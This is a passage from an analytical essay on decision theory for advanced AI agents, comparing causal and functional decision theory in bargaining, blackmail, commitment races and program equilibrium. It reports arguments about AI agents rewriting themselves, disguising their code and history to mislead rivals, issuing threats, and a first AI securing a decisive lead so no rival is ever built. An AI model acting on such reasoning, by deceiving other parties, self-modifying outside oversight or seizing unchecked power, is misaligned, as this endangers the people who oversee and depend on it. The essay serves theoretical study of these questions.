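An FDT agent can even leave a CDT agent worse off than if neither had made threats. An example on Arbital adds a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: a nuclear attack, which makes both players lose 100. The CDT agent moves first. It finds that the FDT agent will defect if the CDT agent cooperates and will attack otherwise. It therefore cooperates and gets 0, while the FDT agent gets 3. If both had defected, each would have got 1.

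### Why a tougher successor does not help

A CDT agent that expects to meet an FDT agent can foresee all this, and might think of sending a tougher bargainer in its place, one that refuses to take less than $5. Yudkowsky argues that it will see no point in building one. His argument has four premises:

1. The FDT agent can predict what the CDT agent will compute, including which successor it will choose to build.
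2. The FDT agent bases its demand on that prediction. It holds out for $9.99 because it predicts a successor that will give in.
3. When the CDT agent chooses a successor, it treats the demand as settled, because it does not believe that anything it builds will cause the demand to change.
4. If the demand is settled at $9.99, a successor that gives in gets one cent and a successor that refuses gets nothing.

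The CDT agent therefore builds a successor that gives in, as the FDT agent predicted. The successor keeps its builder's view of what is settled, so it will design its own successors the same way, and the whole line of descendants gets one cent.

For the same reason, the victim in Retro Blackmail declined to rewrite itself. An FDT agent in the builder's place would see that the demand depends on which successor it builds, so it would build one that refuses, or refuse the demand itself.

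The argument works only if the FDT agent sets its demand by predicting the builder and then keeps to it, whichever successor appears. If the FDT agent instead read the successor's code and then made the best reply, the CDT agent would have a causal reason to build a very hard bargainer, which could hold out for $9.99 and leave the FDT agent with a cent.

Yudkowsky means this when he says that the FDT agent will ignore the CDT agent's attempt to become unexploitable. The CDT agent is therefore right about the causal facts when it treats the demand as fixed, since the demand would stay the same even if the CDT agent built a successor that refuses it. The FDT agent would then lose the whole $9.99. But it expects the CDT agent not to build such a successor, because the CDT agent can see that the demand won't change.

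### How sure the builder has to be

An opponent's stubbornness works on the builder only if the builder is sure of it. Yudkowsky's argument assumes the builder is sure, but a real builder might have doubts. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from the exchange.

Let c be the credence, or subjective probability, that the CDT agent gives to the demand being settled whatever it builds. If the demand is settled, a refusing successor gets nothing. If it is not, suppose that the other side backs down on meeting a refuser and they split the money evenly. A refusing successor is then worth 5(1 − c) dollars. A yielding successor gets whatever the demand leaves it, which is $10 − D if the demand is D. The CDT agent builds a yielder when

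10 − D > 5(1 − c), or equivalently D < 5 + 5c

A demand of $9.99 leaves one cent, so the CDT agent builds a successor that gives in to it only if c exceeds 0.998. But a demand of $7 leaves $3, so the agent builds a successor that gives in to it if c exceeds just 0.4.

| Credence that the demand is settled (c) | Value of a refusing successor | Demand at which the builder is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
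| 0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.4 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 0.8 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 0.98 | $0.10 | $9.90 |
| 0.998 | $0.01 | $9.99 |

An FDT agent that knows c can demand just under 5 + 5c dollars. It gets more than half if the CDT agent gives appreciable weight to the demand being settled, but nearly everything only if the CDT agent is nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky's claim that an FDT agent could take all of a CDT agent's marbles holds at the bottom of the table, but higher up the CDT agent loses by much less.

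If the FDT agent has to guess c, it has a reason to demand less. Suppose it thinks the builder may be either practically certain or have a c of 0.5. A demand of $7.49 succeeds against both kinds of builder, while a demand of $9.99 gets nothing from the less certain one. The larger demand is worthwhile only if the FDT agent is at least 75% sure that the builder is practically certain.

The result also depends on how well a refuser would do against an opponent that had not settled its demand. If such an opponent would give way completely, a successor that held out for $9.99 would get that instead of $5. The CDT agent would then build a successor that gave in to a demand of $7 only if c was above about 0.7. The more the builder expects unsettled opponents to yield, the more reason it has to build an aggressive successor.

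These calculations assume that the successor must respond in the same way whether or not the demand is settled. But Son-of-CDT's policy can have the successor give in to demands that were settled independently of its creation and hold out against all others. A successor that can tell the two apart will take its one cent whenever the demand is settled, even if its builder thought this very unlikely. The builder's doubts therefore help the successor only if it cannot find out whether the demand is settled. An FDT agent has good reason to help it find out, for example by publishing a dated copy of its own code, and a CDT agent would also pay to find out.

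How much an FDT agent can extract thus depends largely on whether it can show that it settled its demand without waiting to see what the CDT agent would build. Showing this seems quite feasible if others can inspect the agent's program, but hard if the agent merely claims to have decided long ago.

### Rebuilding before any rival exists

Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could avoid the problem by acting early. Suppose it can rewrite itself freely, has unlimited computing power, and is so far the only advanced AI. It could then work through the reasoning above and make itself unexploitable before a dangerous rival came along. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would predict that the future FDT agent would ignore the rewriting and hold out for $9.99 regardless.

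At first sight, this argument seems to overlook rivals that do not yet exist. Such a rival has not settled on a demand, and whoever builds it will do so when the CDT agent's successor already exists. If the rival or its designers take the successor into account, the successor's creation will causally affect their demand, so the CDT agent will have an ordinary causal reason to build a refuser. In terms of the table, acting early should make c low.

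Yudkowsky's answer requires the rival to disregard the successor and reason about its builder. The rival could use an old record of the builder's code, or work out what CDT implies for an agent in that position. The CDT agent cannot influence the rival's conclusion however early it acts, because that conclusion depends on nothing that happens after the binding. It could destroy the old records, but it could not prevent others from studying CDT.

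It is less obvious why a rival would reason this way. If a refuser is already in place, holding out for $9.99 gets the rival nothing. The policy helps the rival only if the builder foresaw it, perhaps years in advance, and therefore decided not to build a refuser. So the builder must be good at predicting agents that do not yet exist. A builder of modest ability that cannot predict its future rivals will not be deterred by their stubbornness and may well build a refuser. Cohen's assumption that the builder has unlimited computing power strengthens Yudkowsky's answer, because such a builder could predict its future rivals in detail.

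The objection from timing therefore holds for rivals that will respond to the successor they meet, and for rivals that the builder cannot foresee. It fails if the builder can foresee that an FDT agent will one day exist and will not respond to the successor. It also does not apply to an FDT agent that already exists elsewhere, since that agent may have settled its demand before the CDT agent first ran.

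### Which agents count as sons

Cohen also doubted that an FDT agent could say which agents count as the CDT agent's successors. They could not be all the agents created after a CDT agent has existed, because some human has presumably already followed CDT, and the FDT agent would then have to bully everyone. He asked whether a human-built FDT agent would get one cent from other FDT agents if its creator had an ancestor who followed CDT.

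Narrower definitions do not obviously help. Suppose the FDT agent bullied only later agents whose goals resembled the CDT agent's. Some human followers of CDT have had ordinary human goals, so the FDT agent would bully every later agent with human goals. Suppose instead that it bullied any agent that a CDT agent had made on purpose. The CDT agent could then escape by building an intermediary that built a refuser. Extending the rule to any agent that those agents made on purpose, and so on, would prevent this, but then one engineer who had once followed CDT might be enough to get every AI the engineer worked on bullied, whatever its code.

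Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is as well defined as CDT itself, and that an FDT agent could exploit it just as easily. If that is right, the FDT agent does not need to know the successor's origin. It can read the successor's code, see that the successor gives in to demands settled independently of its creation, and make such a demand.

But this reply covers only successors that give in, and successors that refuse are a harder case. Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent each build a program, and the two programs have identical code that refuses anything below $5. If the FDT rival offers $5 to both, a CDT agent can get $5 by building a refuser, so the demand was not settled after all. If the rival offers $5 to the FDT agent's program and a cent to the CDT agent's, it is treating identical programs differently because of who built them. That fails Arbital's standard of fairness, as Upsilon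 and Omicron did.

One answer, which neither of them gave, is that the rival has a practical reason to distinguish between the two programs. Holding out against refusers built by CDT agents discourages CDT agents from building them, but holding out against refusers built by FDT agents may not discourage anyone. This also suggests defining a son as an agent whose builder chose its bargaining policy by predicting what rivals would demand and treating those demands as fixed. A person whose great-grandmother followed CDT would not qualify, because the great-grandmother did not choose how her descendants would bargain. An AI with an engineer who believed in CDT would qualify only if the engineer had used the theory to choose the AI's bargaining policy.

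The argument requires the rival to know how the successor came to have its policy. Linda Linsefors, another participant in the exchange, questioned whether the rival would know this. A successor could hide its history, persuade the rival that it had always followed something like FDT, or leave the rival unsure. She argued that, with the right changes to itself, the successor would then not be exploitable.

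The strength of this argument depends on how suspicious the rival is. Suppose the rival meets an agent of unknown origin that will either give in to a demand of $9.99 or refuse anything less than $5. If the agent gives in with probability h, demanding $9.99 is worth 9.99h dollars on average, while proposing an even split is worth $5. The rival should demand $9.99 only if h is more than about one half. A CDT agent's successor can therefore avoid the larger demand if the rival cannot tell it apart from other agents and most of them are refusers.

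A CDT agent would also be good at hiding, because hiding works by physical causes. If a disguise will change what the rival demands, the CDT agent will see the benefit and put resources into it. The disguise is less useful against a rival that has a copy of the builder's original code, since that rival can predict the disguise too. It may also hurt the agent, because an agent that conceals its code will find it harder to prove that it will keep its promises.

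### Whether committing in advance is enough

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, rejects the broader claim that agents with theories like FDT would outcompete CDT agents, though he is sympathetic to one-boxing and says he accepted this conclusion very reluctantly. He argues that a two-boxer that expects to meet predictors can commit itself to one-box, or to resist exploitation, without giving up CDT, so it need not fall behind one-boxers in money and power. He also doubts that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to endorse one-boxing, because he knows of no neutral standard by which it is better. Finally, he cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a common class of learning algorithms can settle only on policies that imply two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

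DiGiovanni thinks the theories disagree less often than FDT's supporters suppose. For example, a job candidate may do better by being the sort of person who acts boldly, since interviewers respond to a confident manner, and some people regard this as an everyday version of Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni replies that the candidate can resolve beforehand to be bold, and that this will improve the candidate's manner through ordinary causation.

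A commenter called interstice objected that if CDT agents commit themselves to act like followers of logical decision theory, there is selection pressure towards such theories after all. DiGiovanni answered that CDT agents would act that way only where the commitment causally influences what others predict. Evolution or competition favours agents that others decide to treat well after observing them, not agents that do what would have earned them better treatment if they had been able to influence anyone.

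Interstice and DiGiovanni argued about Counterfactual Mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. The predictor gives the agent $10,000 on heads, but only if the agent would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. Interstice pointed out that a CDT agent would commit in advance to pay, since the commitment is worth $4,950 on average. DiGiovanni said that he meant an agent that had no chance to commit before being asked for the $100. Paying then costs the agent money and brings it nothing, so he expects competition to weed out agents that pay.

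Whether it would do so depends on which agents we count. If the predictor tosses a separate coin for each agent and bases its forecasts on their original code, half the agents that would pay receive $10,000, and as a group they are much richer than those that would refuse. DiGiovanni's conclusion holds if we count only agents that have already seen tails, or if a single toss came up tails for everybody. Competition acts on the group's total wealth, so counting all the agents seems more relevant if such predictors are at all common.

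Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that if CDT agents often turned themselves into FDT agents, it would be fair to say that CDT was losing the competition. He acknowledged that they would really become Son-of-CDT but regarded the difference as usually a technicality. In the Ultimatum Game, the difference may be worth $4.99. Suppose an agent and its successors take part in 100 bargains over $10. In ten of them, the rival has studied the original agent's code and demands $9.99 if it predicts that its opponent will yield, but splits the money evenly if it predicts a refusal. The other 90 end in even splits whichever decision theory the agent uses. A CDT agent and its successors earn $450.10 in total, while an FDT agent earns $500. The CDT agent can't close the gap with any commitment it would think worth making, because the ten rivals have already settled their demands.

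DiGiovanni's claim is thus compatible with much of Yudkowsky's argument. They disagree about how often an agent will meet a rival that predicts its behavior from the code it had before it committed, and there is little evidence either way. Such a prediction is easy to describe but may be very hard to make about a program as capable as the predictor.

### What the exchange meant for AI design

In 2018, Cohen wanted AI safety researchers to shift effort from decision theory to problems he considered more pressing, such as getting an AI to pursue goals about the outside world. He also argued that the first AI of unlimited ability would secure a decisive lead and prevent anyone from ever building a rival. Even a more limited AI would count as a success only if it could do the same. Such an AI would never have to bargain with an equal, so it would gain nothing from a better decision theory.

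Cohen admitted that relying on this would be something of a capitulation, since it does not answer Yudkowsky's argument about bargaining. It also assumes that all possible rivals are within reach, but a lead on Earth gives an AI no power over distant civilizations it might one day meet. Some supporters of FDT add that similar agents can cooperate even if no signal will ever pass between them. They say that most of the value an AI could create may lie in such cooperation, and that a CDT agent and all its successors would forgo it. Causal decision theorists reply that these agents forgo nothing, because no one's actions can affect places that no signal will reach.

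Yudkowsky did not think the first advanced AI had to follow FDT. He thought it should perform some limited task that prevents the next AI, built perhaps three months later and without the right goals, from destroying the world. A CDT agent could plausibly do this, he thought, if it considered only things fairly close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and was not free to modify itself in ways that would remove these limits. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as an AI that carries out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further, but he did not think anyone should attempt those first.

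He still thought logical decision theory was worth studying before building a restricted CDT agent, because the study would show which restrictions were necessary. He compared this to choosing between two methods of sorting a list. Mergesort may be easier to debug than quicksort, but he would rather trust a programmer who chose mergesort after understanding both than one who thought it was the best method they could grasp.

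Yudkowsky has also said that decision theory has several stable end points, of which Son-of-CDT is one. He compares this to goals, since an AI will not necessarily acquire the goals we want just by becoming more capable. If he is right, designers need to settle the decision theory themselves, as Soares and Fallenstein also concluded from Retro Blackmail. Some researchers agree that decision theories resemble values in this respect. Others compare them to the assumptions an agent starts with when it learns from evidence. Agents with different starting assumptions often end up agreeing, but not if one of them began by ruling out the truth.

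The argument applies only to an agent that uses CDT to evaluate every proposed change to itself. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on DiGiovanni's essay, suggested that a real agent probably would not have followed CDT strictly before it adopted an explicit decision theory, so something like FDT might be the first theory it clearly held. People who follow CDT sometimes abandon it because an argument persuades them, without first calculating what abandoning it would cause. An AI that could reconsider its principles in this way might escape the losing position, but it might also reason badly, for example by simulating a rival for so long that the rival gains by committing to a harsh demand.

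## Whether functional decision theory escapes the race

An FDT agent can take nearly everything from a CDT agent because the CDT agent gives in to demands it cannot affect. Another FDT agent would not give in so easily, and when two FDT agents bargain, the outcome depends a good deal on how similar they are.

FDT agents avoid the race when they know they are exact copies of each other. Suppose the two drivers who can lock their steering wheels before a game of Chicken are such agents. Either would gain 1 by binding itself if the other stayed free, but its copy would bind too. If both bind with probability b, each is as likely to win 1 as to lose 1, and they crash, for −10 each, with probability b². Each therefore expects −10b², which is highest when b is zero. The FDT drivers never bind and get 0 each, whereas the CDT drivers bound themselves a tenth of the time and expected −0.1 each.

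FDT gives little guidance in the Ultimatum Game, even when the players are copies of each other. Suppose a coin flip decides which copy proposes, and a single policy covers both roles. Any policy that ends in a deal averages $5 per copy, whether the Proposer offers $1 or $9. FDT therefore rules out policies that end in refusal but doesn't rank the rest.

When the two agents are not copies, they may fail to reach a deal. The Responder wants to appear unconditionally committed to refusing anything under $9, and the Proposer wants to appear unconditionally committed to offering $1. If both succeed, both get nothing. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has derived a solution from plausible first principles, and offers an informal rule instead.

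### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Suppose the Responder thinks $5 is fair. If it refuses everything below $5, it will lose the whole deal to a Proposer who honestly thinks the fair figure is $4.99. If it always accepts a little less than $5, Proposers who foresee this will always offer a little less. Arbital's suggestion is to accept an offer q below $5 with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

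The Responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability (5/6)^1.01, or about 83%. The Proposer keeps $6 if the Responder accepts, so it expects $4.99, a cent less than from an even split. With an exponent of exactly 1, the Proposer would expect $5 from any offer up to $5. The extra 0.01 makes a low offer slightly worse for it than an even split.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
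|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The Responder bears nearly all the loss from a low offer. It tolerates that loss because the rule is meant to remove the Proposer's reason for making low offers.

But the deterrent is very weak. An offer of $1 costs the Proposer only three cents on average, so it is worthwhile if the Responder has more than about a 0.7% chance of being a CDT agent that will accept anything. Arbital describes the same difficulty with threats: a small penalty may not deter somebody who expects to meet easier victims. A larger exponent would be a stronger deterrent. With an exponent of 2, a Proposer offering $1 to a Responder that follows the rule expects only $2.78, and would need a 36% chance of meeting a CDT agent for the offer to be worthwhile. But the Responder would then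 accept an honest offer of $4 only 69% of the time, so honest disagreements would cost more.

A CDT Responder cannot follow this rule unless it has bound itself, because once a $4 offer arrives, it would rather have $4 than nothing. Even if it can bind itself before the Proposer reads its policy, it has no reason to choose this rule, because refusing everything below $9 would do better against a Proposer that makes the best reply.

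Yudkowsky's version of the rule covers that kind of demand. If someone insists on $6 and threatens to leave both sides with nothing otherwise, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then averages just under $5, and committing earlier does not help it. A CDT agent that knows it will face this policy has an ordinary causal reason to build a successor that asks for $5. FDT agents that follow the rule can therefore discourage CDT agents from racing against them, provided the CDT agents know about the policy in time.

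### What different ideas of fairness cost

The rule depends on the two sides roughly agreeing on what split is fair. If they do, neither gains by claiming that its own fair share is larger or smaller than the other thinks. Arbital's candidate for a fair standard is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the total over every order in which the parties might join. In the Ultimatum Game, neither player can get anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of $5. Arbital does not claim to derive this standard from decision theory.

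In the earlier example of dividing $100, one agent relies on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and thinks it should get $66.67, while the other relies on the Nash solution and thinks each should get $50. Suppose the first agent is the Proposer and offers $33.33 in good faith. Under the rule, the Responder accepts about 75% of the time, so the Proposer expects just under $50 and the Responder about $25. They waste a quarter of the surplus on average, but they would have wasted all of it if both had bound themselves absolutely to their own standards.

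The Proposer could avoid the waste by offering $50, which would gain it a few cents. But an agent that always adopted the other side's idea of fairness would give others a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favored them.

A rival could also use the same method against the standard. Suppose it thinks $7 is its fair share, and it punishes anyone who holds out for an even split just enough to make holding out unprofitable. Each side is then trying to give the other a reason to change its standard, and each succeeds only if the other responds to such incentives. Yudkowsky denies that able agents would play a game in which the more sophisticated strategist wins. He would refuse anything below $9 from an opponent foolish enough to try to win that way. But refusing also costs him money, and if two agents each think the other is the fool, they will never reach a deal.

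Arbital extends the rule to threats, using its Prisoner's Dilemma with a nuclear option. Suppose both players follow FDT, and one threatens to attack unless the other cooperates while the threatener defects. If the threat works, the threatener gets 3. Arbital suggests that the victim might instead cooperate with probability 98.8% and attack with probability 1.2%. The threatener then expects 0.988 × 3 − 0.012 × 100, or about 1.76, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

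Alternatively, everybody might ignore blackmail, defined as a threat to harm oneself in order to harm someone else. This definition would have to cover an agent that rewrites itself to enjoy nuclear attacks and then denies that it is threatening anyone.

### The dispute over updateless agents

Yudkowsky holds that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends similarly doubting that whoever commits first must get $9, especially when the argument favours the agent that has thought less.

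Kokotajlo largely agrees about agents that deserve to be called rational. His argument concerned agents that choose by expected consequences alone, and he is not confident that AI developers will avoid building them. Someone who asked experts today for an account of rationality would probably get CDT or something close to it. A system might also learn to decide this way early on, and already be in a race by the time it could improve itself.

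Kokotajlo doesn't think becoming updateless is a safe remedy either, since an agent that does so makes many commitments at once, perhaps before it knows enough to choose them well. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to the resolution.

Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai could not see how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai thought it equally plausible that able agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, with some trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

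People also disagree about whether knowledge can hurt an updateless agent. A CDT driver who sees that the other driver's wheel is locked will swerve, so others can gain by making sure it looks. Yudkowsky points out that an updateless driver can see the locked wheel and still go straight if that was part of the best policy. On his view, such an agent responds to news as it would have wanted to in advance, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless somebody accepts a loss to punish it for knowing something.

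Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts that an updateless agent can learn things. The difficulty is deciding which facts its actions should depend on. Letting them depend on an opponent's behaviour helps avoid crashes but also lets the opponent exploit the agent. An updateless agent makes this decision using its prior, the probabilities it held before learning anything further, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

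Thinking can cause the same trouble as observing. Soto illustrates this with a version of Counterfactual Mugging in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose the agent is asked to pay $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, the agent receives $1,000, provided it would have paid in the odd case. An agent that has not worked out the digit gives each case a probability of one half, and values the policy of paying at $450. An agent that chooses its policy after working out that the digit is odd will refuse. An agent could protect its policy by freezing its beliefs early, but it would then often choose badly elsewhere, because many other decisions benefit from mathematical knowledge.

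Soto argues that the agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned, which would raise the same problem again. If it did not depend on any of those facts, the agent would be relying on its prior.

### How the prior can cause a crash

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, gives a numerical example. Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that foresees her whole policy and then moves first. Winning is worth 0 to her, giving way −1 and crashing −10. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will go straight whatever it does. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. If Alice's prior probability of meeting a crazy predictor is c, always going straight has an expected value of −10c, while swerving whenever the predictor goes straight has an expected value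 of −1. She should therefore always go straight if c is below 0.1.

Suppose that two updateless agents play each other with these payoffs, and each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other is immovable. Each expects −0.5 from always going straight and −1 from giving way, so both always go straight and they crash every time. Seeing the other's locked wheel does not help, because neither agent lets that observation change its policy. They would avoid the crash if they recognized that they reasoned alike, since each would then treat the other's stubbornness as depending on its own. But FDT includes no general method for finding out whether they reason alike.

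Soto doubts that superintelligent agents would all settle on the same degree of updatelessness or reliably coordinate. A more capable agent knows more game theory, but its opponents are also harder to predict. Competition might eliminate agents that stake everything on their priors, much as gamblers who bet everything tend to go broke. It might instead favour them, because agents that always adjust to their opponents can lose their resources to exploitation.

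### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also omit a possibility. Macé and colleagues consider a case in which Alice has not thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor go straight and realizes that it might be crazy.

They propose that Alice should be open-minded. She works out what prior she should have had if she had thought of this possibility, then follows the policy that would have looked best under that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because she does not treat the predictor's move as evidence about which kind it is. If she decides her prior should have given crazy predictors a 50% probability, always going straight would have been worth −5, so she swerves and gets −1. If she decides on 5%, she still goes straight.

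A normal predictor can exploit an Alice of the first kind. It foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors, so it goes straight and she swerves. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to revise its policy whenever revising would make it exploitable, but this version crashes into predictors that really are crazy. They prefer the exploitable version because it follows the best policy according to Alice's new beliefs.

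This seems a reasonable way to correct a badly informed commitment, but agents still have a reason to race. An opponent may gain by choosing what to bring to the agent's attention. Macé and colleagues also note that others may find a closed-minded agent easier to simulate, which would make its commitments more effective. An open-minded agent that expected this might want to become closed-minded.

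### Programs that read each other

Commitments can be conditional. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "program equilibrium" for games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each then gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

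This works only for identical programs, so Arbital describes a more flexible one called FairBot. An early version cooperates if it runs the other program and finds that it cooperates, but two copies of it would go on running each other forever. A later version cooperates if it can prove, in a fixed system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. One might expect two of these to wait for each other indefinitely, but they cooperate:

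1. If the system contained a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate.
2. The system can therefore prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true.
3. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself.
4. So the proof exists, and both programs find it.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely exploit that program. A program called PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, defects against programs that always cooperate, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

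CDT agents can also use program equilibrium, as long as each submits its program before the other program reads it. Submitting a conditional cooperator then causes the other program to cooperate. Son-of-CDT can therefore cooperate with programs that read its code after its creation. By contrast, a CDT agent that chooses its own move after FairBot has moved will defect.

Being able to read each other's code does not settle how players divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates only through a lottery: 51% of the time both cooperate, and 49% of the time it defects while the other cooperates. It defects against anyone who refuses the lottery. The other player gets 1.02 by agreeing and at most 1 by refusing, so agreeing is its best reply, and the first player gets 2.49. If both players submit programs like this, each set to take the larger share, both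 end up defecting. The players are in a race again, this time over which program to submit, and they have to choose before seeing each other's code.

An agent might try to avoid this by promising to drop any demand that turns out to clash with the other side's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, points out that a rival that learned of this promise could safely make a very high demand. An agent that fears this may prefer to keep its own demand unconditional.

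### Commitments with a revocable period

Another proposal is to give every commitment a trial period. Two drivers might register their commitments with a public system that records their order, and each commitment would become final only after an hour. Before then, each driver submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw, which the system opens only when it is too late to change. Only the driver who registered later may make its decision depend on the other's, for example by withdrawing if the other confirms. This gives the later driver a safe way to retreat if both have committed to going straight.

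The seals are meant to prevent a new race. If a driver could prove early that its decision was final, it could pressure the other, so each would hurry to do so. The hour also gives both sides time to notice that their commitments clash, which may be hard to see in a complicated dispute, and to look for an outcome that is better for both.

This system relies on ordinary causation, so CDT agents could use it as readily as FDT agents. But everyone would have to trust the registry's record of the order, and nobody could be able to commit faster elsewhere. A program that can rewrite its own code to make itself unable to back down can commit faster that way, and a CDT agent would do so if its rivals would see the result in time. The other participants might therefore have to punish commitments made outside the system. Even inside it, the later driver could refuse to withdraw in the hope of gaining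 a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also defeat the seals by announcing its final decision and handing it to a reliable third party to submit.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AI systems could end up in conflict because each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and both might do so before discovering that the demands total 120%.

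Its research agenda concentrates on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The main idea is to reduce the damage done when bargaining fails, while the agents still make the same demands as they would if the damage were as great as before. They don't need to agree on what is fair.

Chicken shows why the demands must stay the same. In the equilibrium described earlier, each driver binds with probability 0.1, a crash has a payoff of −10, and each driver's expected payoff is −0.1. Suppose they fit bumpers that change the crash payoff to −2. If they still bind with probability 0.1, each expects −0.02. But if they adjust to the milder crash, they will bind half the time and expect −0.5, five times worse than without bumpers. Each driver has a reason to adjust, since binding now has a higher expected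 payoff. The improvement therefore needs some way to stop the parties from becoming more aggressive in response.

The agenda describes two ways to carry out the idea. One is to give the agent a surrogate goal, something additional to care about, so that threats can target that instead. Suppose the blackmailed program from the earlier examples came to care about some harmless event, and gave in to threats involving that event as often as it would have to threats against the market. A researcher who would also lose $150 million in a crash would prefer to threaten the harmless event. If the program then refused to pay, the researcher would carry out the threat, but nobody would lose real money.

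The other method is a renegotiation program, which makes its usual demand but proposes a less destructive outcome if the demands clash. In one example, two AI systems negotiate over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the clash would lead one to set off a doomsday device. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but without the device.

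An improvement that benefits everyone may still fail if the agents prefer different improvements, or if one suspects that the other has raised its demands because it expects a milder conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that in 2024 DiGiovanni and others found conditions under which agents would each choose to take part, and would end up no worse off than if they had conceded everything. The Center wants to relax some of the result's assumptions. It is also unsure whether an agent must show only that its demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part, or also that they don't depend on whether it expected the other side to take part.

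A surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal still has something to lose from the threats it will face. Developers could also prevent the use of surrogate goals by accident. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would rule out a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced systems will probably use these methods by default, but it is not certain enough to rely on this.

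CDT agents can use surrogate goals and renegotiation programs when their opponents will see and respond to them. But these methods don't improve a CDT agent's weak bargaining position, because they leave demands unchanged. A successor that would have given in to a demand for $9.99 still gives in to it.

### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, is more optimistic and argues that capable agents don't need to hurry. An agent must settle its commitment before it simulates its rivals and learns theirs, but it can delay the simulation as long as it likes. The only other deadline is the point at which it has thought so much that no other agent has enough computing power to simulate it. Very simple agents might win by being obviously immovable, but the essay argues that such agents have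 no power of their own, and that anyone bargaining with one is really bargaining with its builder.

Each agent would therefore choose a moderate demand without looking at the other's, along with a rule for limiting the damage if the demands overlap. Suppose both claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The process settles when each holds 47%, so a small overlap leaves each agent three points below an even split. The extra punishment is necessary because a greedy agent could otherwise claim 70% and still keep 49% whenever its bluff failed.

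The same rule penalizes larger mistakes much more heavily. If both had claimed 60%, as the two locked-in successors did, each would get 20% and they would destroy 60% of the pie. The proposal therefore depends on each agent guessing fairly accurately what the other will claim.

A CDT agent would find the advice hard to follow because, like the CDT driver, it sees a benefit in looking. It would have to bind itself not to look, and would see a reason to do so only if its rivals were likely to find out.

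By 13 April 2025 the essay's author had become less certain of the solution and gave it a 75% chance of working. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that made itself immovable before learning that the agent would yield. The exception saves the agent from fighting such rivals. It also seems not to encourage rivals to make themselves immovable, because it applies only to those whose decision it could not have influenced. But if agents generally add the exception, those that make themselves immovable before learning of it will win, and the race may return.

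A commenter answered that refusing an immovable rival punishes its earlier decision to become immovable. If potential rivals come to expect refusals, fewer will make themselves immovable. The essay's author thought this might be right, even for a rival too simple to simulate the FDT agent, since the two might still share some simpler piece of reasoning. In that case the rival's decision would depend logically on the FDT agent's refusal, and the FDT agent would have a reason to refuse. If they share no such reasoning and the rival learns nothing of the FDT agent's policy beforehand, refusing only loses the deal.

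## Whether wanting to be bound counts against causal decision theory

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will pay to stop itself from following CDT later. Critics take this as evidence that CDT is the wrong theory of rational choice, because following the right theory would hardly lead an agent to abandon it. Causal decision theorists mostly agree that the agent should pay, but deny that this shows how it should choose once the boxes in Newcomb's problem are in front of it.

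### The assistant hired in the morning

The critics' standard example is the assistant whom a CDT agent hires for $100 before Omega's scan and would pay to send away that evening. Suppose somebody unexpectedly offers to send him away for another $100. Arbital points out that the agent would accept even if it believed Omega had foreseen this and left box B empty. It would then finish the day with $800, compared with $1,000 if it had never hired the assistant and, with a perfect predictor, $999,900 if it had kept him.

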